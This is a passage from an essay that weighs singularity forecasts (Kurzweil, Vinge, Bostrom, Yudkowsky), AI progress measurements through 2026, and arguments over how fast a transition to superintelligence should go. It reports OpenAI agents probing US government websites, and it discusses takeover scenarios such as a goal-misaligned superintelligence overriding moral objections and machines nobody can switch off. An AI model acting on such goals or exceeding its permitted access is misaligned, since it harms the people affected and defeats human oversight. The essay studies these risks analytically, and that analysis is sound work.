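| 8-bit | 661 | 4.1 × 10^14 | 26 times | 2018 |
| 4-bit | 1,321 | 8.3 × 10^14 | 13 times | 2019 |
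| 4-bit with sparsity | 2,642 | 1.7 × 10^15 | 6.5 times | 2020 |

The last row overstates the card's speed because it counts multiplications that the chip skips when one of the numbers is zero. The lower precisions are still a reasonable choice, because trained networks run well on 8-bit numbers and sometimes on 4-bit ones. Chip designers achieved part of the hundredfold saving that Kurzweil had assumed, since this card is 16 times faster at 4 bits than at 32.

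Converting to 2000 dollars would improve every row by a factor of about 1.7. But the price excludes the rest of the computer, and programs rarely run at peak speed. The smaller RTX 4080, at $1,199, gave less computation per dollar at every precision. So Kurzweil missed by between two and seven years of progress on his own curve, which is not a bad error for a forecast made 22 years ahead.

The double exponential is the part of Kurzweil's theory that failed. Computing per dollar kept growing fast, but by his own figures the growth didn't speed up as he had predicted. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he wrote that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as when his 2005 book came out. His 2001 formula implies a gain of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023. He now gives the doubling time as about sixteen months, whereas the formula implied eleven months by 2023.

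Some recent analyses found still slower growth. *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a forum post, mentions their estimates of a doubling time of two to three years, which gives a gain of only 64 to 512 times over 18 years. The post disputes them as guides to the future and argues that Kurzweil's trend continued through 2023, with AMD's RX 7600 graphics card as the newest point. That card cost $269 and did about 21.5 trillion 32-bit calculations a second, or 8 × 10^13 per $1,000, which is less than a hundredth of what the formula gives. A gap of that size is easy to overlook on a chart that covers about twenty powers of ten.

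Kurzweil also expected a supercomputer to match one brain by 2010. The fastest machine at the end of that year reached about an eighth of his figure for the brain. Later machines passed that figure in 2012 by peak speed and in 2013 by measured speed. Moravec's forecast was more accurate. He expected cheap machines in the 2020s to perform 10^14 instructions a second, which is roughly what the RTX 4090 provides.

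The price of a single machine mattered less than either man supposed. The companies that built the leading AI systems bought tens of thousands of chips and ran them together for months, rather than waiting for $1,000 computers to match a brain.

### Short and long Turing tests

In 2002 Kurzweil made a $20,000 bet about the Turing test with Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus. Kapor bet that "By 2029 no computer — or machine intelligence — will have passed the Turing test" (quoted in *How hard should the Turing test be?*, 2014). Three judges each interview the machine and three humans for two hours apiece. To pass, the machine must convince at least two judges that it is human and also do well when the judges rank all four by how human they seemed.

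Most actual tests have been much shorter. In two preregistered experiments published in 2025, judges chatted for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time, then said which they thought was the human. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1, with the same instructions, 56 per cent of the time, which was too close to half to distinguish from guessing. The persona seems to have mattered a great deal, since GPT-4o, without it, got 21 per cent, slightly less than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

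The time limit may also affect whether a machine passes the Turing test. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) followed Turing's original instructions more closely and set no time limit. Only one participant mistook the machine for the human, and the researchers called claims that a machine had passed the test premature. But they tested GPT-4, an older model, so their result can't show whether a longer conversation would expose a newer one.

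The most recent result comes from Finland, where the researchers expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), the judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. Subtracting the wrong share from the right share gives an identification ratio of 0.03, where zero means chance. The model passed by the researchers' preregistered criterion.

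That criterion is easy to meet in a small experiment. With 36 games, the uncertainty runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, so judges could have an advantage that the test was too small to detect. But the guesses judges made during the games, like their final ones, showed no clear advantage. Of these 178 guesses, 66 were right and 70 were wrong.

A pass under the rules of the bet would mean more, because a judge with two hours can teach the machine something new, come back to it later and look for contradictions. Kurzweil says these rules make the test much harder than other versions. In 2014, when a chatbot called Eugene Goostman supposedly passed by posing as a thirteen-year-old boy, he found it lacking and did not claim the money.

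Barnett (2020) put Kurzweil's bet to users of the forecasting site Metaculus in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and their forecasts have since given him an 85 per cent chance of winning. Their median date was May 2029 for a similar question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (Metaculus, 2022).

The test has also become an odd measure of intelligence. Kurzweil points out that to pass, a machine must hide many of its abilities, since instantly solving any mathematics problem would reveal that it isn't human. A machine could be far better than people at most intellectual work and still fail because it was bad at pretending to be human.

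### An unexpected route

People seldom quote Kurzweil's most impressive forecast. In 2001 he wrote that computers would be able to read and understand text on their own by the second decade of the century, and that people could then have them read all of the world's literature. Something close to this happened, but in the opposite order. Large language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, and they came to understand language, to the extent that they do, by first processing enormous amounts of it.

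Kurzweil mentioned training large neural networks as one possibility, but he called copying the brain "the most compelling scenario". He expected billions of blood-cell-sized robots to scan it from inside by 2030. No such robots exist. In 2024 researchers finished a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has around 600,000 times as many, and a wiring map alone doesn't explain how a brain works.

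Vinge had thought that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building AI. But the large gains since 2010 have been in machines, and the people using them have changed little, though one can argue that a programmer with a chatbot is an example of amplified intelligence. In 2010 Vinge still listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, and he called one of them, a world full of tiny networked sensors and processors, a "clearcut, credible path". He was more perceptive about AI, naming driverless cars and machine translation as the areas to watch over the next few years. Both improved greatly.

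More's expectation that very long lives would come before superintelligence also looks wrong. Neither has arrived, but AI has advanced far more than the treatment of ageing. Nobody has lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122. Good made the best guess about the route to superintelligence in 1965, when he favoured artificial neural circuits.

This order of events supports both sides of the argument about speed. AI has advanced through a method of learning, the kind of method Chalmers thought engineers could keep improving. That makes a quick move from human-level AI to superintelligence somewhat more plausible. But molecular assemblers have not come first, so a superintelligence would have to start with ordinary laboratories and factories, which supports More's view that physical change would take time.

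### A surge or the start of a takeoff?

In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) said that people might disagree about when a soft takeoff began and ended, and they already do. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", and in October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had begun that year. Both have an interest in saying so. Altman also said that there was no single tipping point, only "one crazy exponential", which is much closer to More's surge than to Vinge's blink of an eye.

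Measurements are more useful than announcements for judging these forecasts. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. A correction in March 2026 lowered the recent values by up to 20 per cent. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) found that METR's horizon doubled every 4.2 months when measured at 80 per cent success instead of 50.

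Growth became faster around 2024. It is hard to tell whether it is still speeding up, because the newest models have reached the limit of what the tests can measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. These tasks therefore can't detect a takeoff even if one is under way.

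The Epoch Capabilities Index has not run out in this way. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI's September 2026 update on the trend gives an average of 14 points a year since September 2024. The rise looks steady since 2024, and faster than before. However, the index is an artificial scale, and nobody knows whether going from 160 to 170 is as large a step as going from 130 to 140. Developers have also increased their computing power exponentially over this period, so similar gains have taken much more computation each year.

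Anthropic has tried to measure the feedback loop itself. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from below 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which is a reason for caution. Also in September, it reported no sustained twofold acceleration.

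Amdahl's law explains how Claude can do a quarter of the work without doubling the pace of research. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go at most 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly.

### Why forecasters still disagree

Experts who see these figures draw very different conclusions. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it did, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have unusually good prediction records. To qualify, a system had to outperform professionals at the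 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, expects something much faster. In that scenario, superintelligence arrives only about a year after AI that programs better than any human. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) puts the doubling time of METR's horizon at 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, a horizon of 16 hours would grow to a working month in a little over a year.

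Part of the disagreement comes from the definition, since a system could automate AI research long before it outperformed the best lawyers and accountants. The Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That counts against the slow forecast, though most occupations, unlike most benchmarks, don't consist of tidy tasks with clear answers.

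The larger disagreement is about what happens once machines can do all of AI research, and present trends provide very little evidence about that. The table shows the maximum speed of research in two hypothetical worlds, assuming that the work AI does takes no time. In the first, AI can eventually take over every part of the research. In the second, a fifth of the work always has to wait for people or slow experiments.

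| Share of research AI could do without the bottleneck | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 5 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 5 times |

The two worlds are identical up to 80 per cent, so measuring a modest acceleration at 26 per cent would not have shown which one was real. Steady progress today therefore does not refute a hard takeoff later. It doesn't support one either, since progress would look the same in a world heading for a permanent fivefold limit. Estimates of the returns to research, such as those of Cunningham and colleagues, are more informative than the trend lines, but they are still too rough to settle the question.

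The record counts against one early version of the hard takeoff. Yudkowsky expected a program to get stuck below human level and then quickly surpass it. Instead, AI systems have spent several years moving through the range of human abilities, better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and the public has used them throughout. A sudden jump could still come, but it would have to start from systems that are already very capable.

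Decisive evidence might also come late. Claude's share at Anthropic rose by about 25 points in six months. Purely as an illustration, if it kept rising at that rate, it would reach 80 per cent in about thirteen months and 99 per cent less than five months after that. No one would be able to tell the two worlds apart before those last few months.

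## Would a fast transition be desirable?

People who argue over whether a fast transition would be good are often answering different questions. Some ask whether a posthuman future is worth having at all. Others ask whether it would be better to reach it in 2035 than in 2085, or whether the transition from human-level to vastly superhuman intelligence should take two weeks or forty years. A person could want a posthuman future, and want it soon, but still want the transition to take decades.

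Most of the benefits come at the end of the transition, so when they arrive depends on both when it starts and how long it takes. A transition that begins in 2035 and takes forty years ends in 2075. A sixty-year-old who hopes for a cure for ageing therefore has a reason to want the transition to start early and go quickly, even if going quickly is more dangerous.

### Would a posthuman future be worth having?

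In Hanson's 1998 discussion, Broderick was amazed that many people denounced the idea of living indefinitely on the grounds that life is sweet only because it ends. He asked whether freedom requires somebody else to be a slave, or whether people enjoy their health only because others have cancer. He accepted that some people would waste an endless life and that others would choose to end it, but he expected most to use the time to learn and explore. In *A Letter to Mother Nature* (1999), More announced that humans would no longer put up with ageing and death.

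Broderick's reply leaves open whether the being who enjoys the long life would still be the person who wanted it. Vinge thought that a mind of fixed capacity would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. To avoid this it would have to grow, and he wondered what fellow-feeling the enlarged mind could have for the one it started as. Chislenko noted that changing something beyond recognition, even for the better, looks much like destroying it, and called this "death forward". He advised people to think of themselves as processes instead of fixed things. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, was not reassured by such ideas. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) thought that people who moved their minds into machines would probably not remain human in any sense we understand.

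Chislenko's advice is easier to accept when change is gradual. A woman of seventy has little in common with the child she was at seven, but few people think of growing up as a kind of death, partly because each year's change is small. This is a reason to want the transition to a posthuman future to be slow, but it doesn't count against that future itself.

Vinge also thought that the human race might become extinct, and that this might not be the scariest possibility. Posthumans might still want minds of roughly human ability to run their equipment. Some of these minds might do nothing but process signals. Others might be very human-like but so single-minded that people today would put them in a mental hospital. He cited Good's rule, "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors", but admitted that most of his friends didn't believe in it, because it is hard to say what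 a superior being would gain from it.

Brin asked which kind of posthuman future people had in mind. He disliked the prospect of everyone merging into one enormous being that thinks a single thought at a time, but he could imagine people remaining individuals while contributing to a shared planetary mind. He also wondered whether people could design artificial successors that thought of themselves as human. Bostrom similarly argued that the outcome would depend on the values of the first superintelligence. The term "posthuman future" covers both Broderick's centuries of music and science and Vinge's enslaved signal processors, so nobody can sensibly approve or reject it as a whole.

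### Yudkowsky's "Yes"

In 1998 Yudkowsky asked whether the singularity was a good thing and answered "Yes." His argument had four steps:

1. Moral questions have true answers, even if people don't know them.
2. Superintelligent beings would be better at finding these answers, more likely to be influenced by them and better equipped to act on them.
3. Someone who doesn't know what is good should therefore aim to create higher intelligence.
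4. If this reasoning is wrong, the new minds will discover the mistake and change their behaviour.

He warned readers that his first allegiance was to the singularity, not to humanity, and said he didn't know whether the new minds would improve people or take them apart for spare atoms. If they exterminated people, he wrote, their reasons would be so compelling that anyone equally intelligent would agree with them.

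He also opposed giving machines fixed goals, because a machine whose goal was to serve humans might come to interpret "humans" or "serve" differently. He preferred a machine whose goals rested only on logic, because he expected it to become inert if its reasoning went wrong.

The weak point is step 2, which assumes that anything that knows what is good will also want to do it. In the same discussion, Bostrom saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, although he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one. He thought that any tendency for intelligent beings to adopt worthier goals was at most a law of human psychology. He later used the name "orthogonality thesis" for the general idea that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

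A bench-making machine could know more about ethics than any philosopher and use that knowledge only to predict who would try to stop it. Step 4 then fails as well. The machine would recognise the moral objection to its plans as correct and carry on, because the objection would not change how many benches it could make.

Yudkowsky's argument could hold if every mind that understood moral truths were motivated to act on them. Some philosophers believe something like this about rational beings, but he gave no reason to believe it about machines. He did see part of the risk, writing that he could be "suicidally wrong" if morality was arbitrary and differed from one observer to another, although immortality and godhood might be worth the gamble.

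If machines automatically became morally better as they became more intelligent, a takeoff lasting a few hours would be safe, because nobody would need to correct them. But if intelligence and goals are independent, people have to get the machines' goals right before a hard takeoff begins, because they would have almost no time to fix them afterwards.

Yudkowsky later rejected his own view. By 2001 he was working on how to design AI that would be friendly to people, which would be unnecessary if every superintelligence were good. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, a 2008 post on *Overcoming Bias*, he recalled having believed that any superintelligence would automatically do what was right. By then he thought he had confused what is right with an argument that would persuade every possible mind, and he no longer believed such an argument existed.

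In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which called for a worldwide ban on developing advanced AI. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) says they still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. So Yudkowsky has reversed his views on the danger and the timing, but apparently still thinks a posthuman future could be good.

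### The case for arriving sooner

Both More and Brin wanted an early transition, More because people were dying in the meantime. Brin thought weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly among nations, groups and individuals that humanity was doomed without "a rapid expansion in sanity and wisdom".

Brin had a good reason to want people to become wiser soon, but more intelligence would not necessarily make them wiser. A machine that helps governments settle disputes might also help a small group design a disease. Joy shared Brin's fear about weapons but reached the opposite conclusion. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and large facilities, but he expected genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics to require little more than knowledge. All three could also produce things that copy themselves, and Joy pointed out that one self-copying robot can become many, while a bomb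 blows up only once. On this view, faster technical progress would make Brin's problem worse unless defences improved at least as quickly as weapons.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated how much a delay in settling space might matter if future people count as much as present ones. He took the local supercluster to contain about 10^13 stars, which could support 10^23 people if each star could support 10^10. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so every second of delay loses roughly 30 trillion possible lives of a hundred years each. If the minds ran on computers instead, he estimated the loss at about 10^29 lives a second.

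Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to be an overwhelming argument for haste. Extinction would eliminate a future that might last for billions of years, of which a delay would lose only a few. He wrote that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

The figure is easy to check. Suppose the future lasts T years, every year is equally valuable, and the chance of reaching it is P. Its expected value is then P × T. Raising P by one percentage point is worth a delay of D years if

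(P + 0.01)(T − D) > P × T

If the future would last a billion years, a delay that raises its probability from 99 to 100 per cent is worthwhile if it lasts no more than 10 million years. If the probability rises from 50 to 51 per cent, the limit is almost 20 million years, because the expected loss from a delay is smaller when the future is less likely to happen. Bostrom's figure is therefore correct for a future of a billion years, and too low for a longer one.

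The calculation depends heavily on valuing distant years as much as near ones. If each year counts for just 0.1 per cent less than the one before, raising the chance from 50 to 51 per cent is worth a delay of only about 20 years. Even then, it is worth waiting a long time to improve safety. The calculation also assumes that the delay reduces the risk, which it would not do if people spent the time on something else.

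### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom noted in 2003 that the answer changes for someone who cares only about people who exist or will exist anyway. For them, extinction is terrible because it kills billions of people, but the lives that never begin are not a further loss. They also have a strong reason to want a fast transition, since people who die of old age before the technology arrives won't benefit from it.

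In 2026 he worked out this view in detail. He compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, so never building the machine would also cost lives. He assumed that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, then increases average life expectancy if

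(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

An average also doesn't show who lives and who dies. By the same arithmetic, a launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would be an improvement, because it would raise the average from 40 years to 42. Hardly anyone would accept such a launch, and Bostrom did not present the simple model as a full account of what people should accept.

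His next model allows people to wait while researchers make the machine safer. Let p be the risk at the start, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ the present yearly risk of death and m₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch. The delay that gives people the longest average life is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this comes out negative. With his figures, m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. The table shows some of the results.

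| Risk if launched now | Safety work cuts the risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no delay | no delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | no delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | no delay | 9 years | 4 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2 years |

Long delays make sense only when the danger is great and safety work is fairly slow. If that work is very fast, people don't need to wait long, and if it is extremely slow, waiting often isn't worth it.

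If any delay is worthwhile, the formula also gives the risk remaining at launch as (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), whatever the risk was at the start. When safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, the formula implies that people should launch once the chance of killing everyone has fallen to 19 per cent. Another year of work would then reduce the risk by about two percentage points, but ordinary deaths during that year would cancel the benefit.

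But the model exaggerates those ordinary deaths. It gives everyone the same 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, which would mean around 200 million deaths a year worldwide. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.75 per cent of the population. The rate is this low because most people are decades away from old age. With 0.75 per cent in the formula, the best delay for a starting risk of 20 per cent and safety progress of 10 per cent a year rises from eight months to about eleven years. The true best delay would be somewhat shorter, since the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older. Even so, a view that counts only existing people supports much longer delays than those in the table.

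Bostrom also let extra years matter less as a life gets longer, because most people would refuse to bet their lives on a coin toss that might double their remaining years. He used a curve from health economics, which lowers the limit only from 97 to about 93 per cent in the simple choice between launching now and never launching. He also found that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable, so giving priority to the worst off would usually shorten the best delay.

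Bostrom thought that people who say seventy good years are enough confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cited a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. That is evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show how much anyone would value a thousand more years.

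The mathematician Olle Häggström rejected the whole approach in *Full speed ahead*, calling Bostrom's position accelerationist and, under present circumstances, "abhorrent". In the comments on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic expected people to quote the surgery comparison in support of haste while ignoring everything the model leaves out. The reply was that counting only existing people is not the correct view all things considered, but may be part of it. In the preface to an online version of the paper, Bostrom wrote that he had planned to analyse the risk to humanity's whole future but set this aside because the text was already so long.

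*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against other threats to humanity that build up while people wait. In a model of this kind, if those threats have a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying humanity each year and safety work cuts the remaining AI risk by 10 per cent each year, people should launch when the AI risk has fallen to about 1 per cent. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish people who wanted to survive would accept a higher risk.

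### Should the passage itself be quick?

The one serious argument for a fast transition is that the intermediate period may be the most dangerous part. In 1998 Yudkowsky described a period that might last a generation, in which slightly superhuman minds were at work but none was powerful enough to take control. He expected societies to break down and nanotechnology to create a risk of wars worse than nuclear ones. Going straight to a powerful AI would avoid this period.

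If such a period carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, the total risk is about 18 per cent over twenty years but only 0.04 per cent over two weeks. A hard takeoff would then be safer if hurrying added less than about 18 percentage points of risk. Yudkowsky thought at the time that hurrying added very little, because he expected superintelligence to be good. Without that belief, the added risk could easily be larger than the risk avoided.

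The main argument for a slow transition is that it gives people time to learn from mistakes. If governments and companies need two years to notice a problem, understand it and correct it, they could do this ten times in a 20-year transition. If the transition took a few weeks, they would have to get everything important right at the start. Joy, who had spent 20 years trying to make computers reliable, thought people tended to overestimate their ability to design things.

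He used the atomic bomb to show how little time people may have. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan within a month. In June 1946 the United Nations received a plan for international control of nuclear energy but never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both countries had tested hydrogen bombs. The chance to prevent an arms race lasted four years at most, and a takeoff of a few weeks would leave far less time for diplomacy.

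A sudden takeoff could also give enormous power to whoever gets there first. According to the summary in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Wiblin's (2026) interview with the philosopher, a laboratory that starts a year behind stays about a year behind if progress is steady. But if self-improvement makes progress accelerate sharply, the first laboratory to reach that point could end up many years ahead. For example, a laboratory that speeds up its research tenfold does two and a half years' work in three months. Competitors who know this have a reason to take risks to be first.

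Other people could fall behind too. Sandberg's argument that technology spreads and narrows such gaps holds only if the technology has time to spread. Joy feared that genetic engineering could divide people into unequal species, which would undermine the equality that democracy rests on. Benford expected those left behind to be envious and angry, and noted that even superhuman beings would have to protect their supplies from them. Having to protect supplies might restrain a small group only slightly ahead, but probably not one that no longer needed anybody's cooperation.

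A slow transition has its own danger, which Joy found described in a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski described people letting machines make more and more decisions because the machines decided better, until society was too complicated for people to run and nobody could switch the machines off. This could happen without any machine seizing power and without any obvious emergency. A slower transition therefore helps only if people use the time to check which decisions they are handing over and keep the ability to take them back.

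### Changing the order of inventions

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, which he called differential technological development. He thought it would be almost impossible to ban a profitable technology everywhere, but that people could influence which technologies came first. For instance, researchers could hurry to develop vaccines and sensors for detecting diseases while governments delayed the spread of biological weapons.

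The order in which technologies arrive matters because delaying one by a year can be more useful than delaying them all by a year. If a dangerous organism arrives in 2040 and a defence against it in 2045, the world is exposed for five years. Delaying both by ten years would leave the gap at five years. Bringing the defence forward by five years would close the gap without delaying either.

Bostrom argued that superintelligence should be among the technologies developed early, because people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway and it could help with other threats. For example, it could design defences against nanotechnology soon after the first dangerous machines appeared. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. This is a good argument for developing superintelligence first, but it doesn't show that people should hurry towards it before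 they know how to control its goals. By Bostrom's own principle, they should speed up research on controlling AI more than research on making it powerful.

Vinge had hoped it would be safer for people to amplify their own intelligence instead of building separate machines. They would then take part in the change, and the new minds would begin with human memories and concerns. By the end of his essay, he claimed only that this approach might give people more options. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans had evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a machine built from nothing might turn out to be kinder than an enhanced person. His objection is sound, but it shows only that such a machine might be kinder, and the machine could just as well have goals unrelated to human welfare.

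Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous research, an idea he called relinquishment. His best precedent was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Treaties against biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) followed. Within weeks, Max More replied to Joy in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He called relinquishment unrealistic and accused Joy of ignoring people who had already thought hard about these technologies.

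The history partly supports both. The American decision shows that a country can give up a weapon it knows how to make. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years afterwards. Joy recognised that his proposal would be harder to enforce, because companies were developing the new technologies for commercial purposes. Inspectors would need access to business secrets and private computers.

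### The dispute in 2026

By 2026 the heads of AI companies were publicly arguing about how fast AI should advance. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside the companies, for the industry to coordinate how fast it advances, and for international cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators without waiting for other companies. The news agency ANI (September 2026) reported that Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would accept outside evaluators too. Earlier that year, Häggström had counted Amodei and Bostrom among the accelerationists.

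Amodei's proposal is much milder than the ban Yudkowsky and Soares want. It is closer to the policy Bostrom summed up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards a system capable of superintelligence and then pausing before using it fully. Bostrom expected safety research to advance fastest just after such a system exists, because researchers could then study it directly. In many of his examples, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years.

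He also wanted the length of the pause to depend on tests, not on a date fixed in advance. In his model, a system with a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe fails half its tests. If nobody improved it in the meantime, it would pass five in a row only about 3 per cent of the time, so the tests would probably expose it. A system with a 20 per cent risk would pass five in a row about a third of the time, and one with a 10 per cent risk about 59 per cent of the time, so the tests can't reliably tell a moderately dangerous system from a safer one.

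Bostrom's plan needs a point where people can stop. If progress from human level to superintelligence takes several years, researchers can halt halfway, run tests and decide what to do. If it takes hours, the system may pass the halfway stage before anyone has finished the first test. People who think such a fast takeoff is likely therefore have to slow down earlier, even though safety research would be less productive then.

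A pause could also make the later transition more abrupt. If companies stopped training more powerful models for two years while the supply of computer chips kept growing at 3.3 times a year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues assumed, they would have about eleven times as much computing power when training resumed and could make several years' progress at once. Bostrom lists this among many ways a pause could backfire, along with driving research into secret military projects and turning into a permanent ban. A pause that also limited the supply of chips would avoid the sudden jump, but it would require governments to control a much larger part of the economy.

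Some powerful people rejected a general slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg suggested the industry didn't need one, and said Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026). President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, September 2026).

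Meta's delay shows that a company can act alone, but competition limits how long it can wait. Bostrom thought a voluntary pause by the leading company was relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. He also noted that any lead a company had was only a few months. A pause of several years would therefore need an agreement among companies, and probably among countries.

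Ord thinks that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence. He argues that people now have to imagine why advanced AI might be dangerous, but that if progress is gradual they will be able to see what existing systems can do. There is some evidence for this. In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models after its agents had probed American government websites, the Associated Press reported that month. The United States and China also agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Neither government promised to slow down. Ord's argument also depends on the transition being gradual, since a sudden one would give governments no warning.
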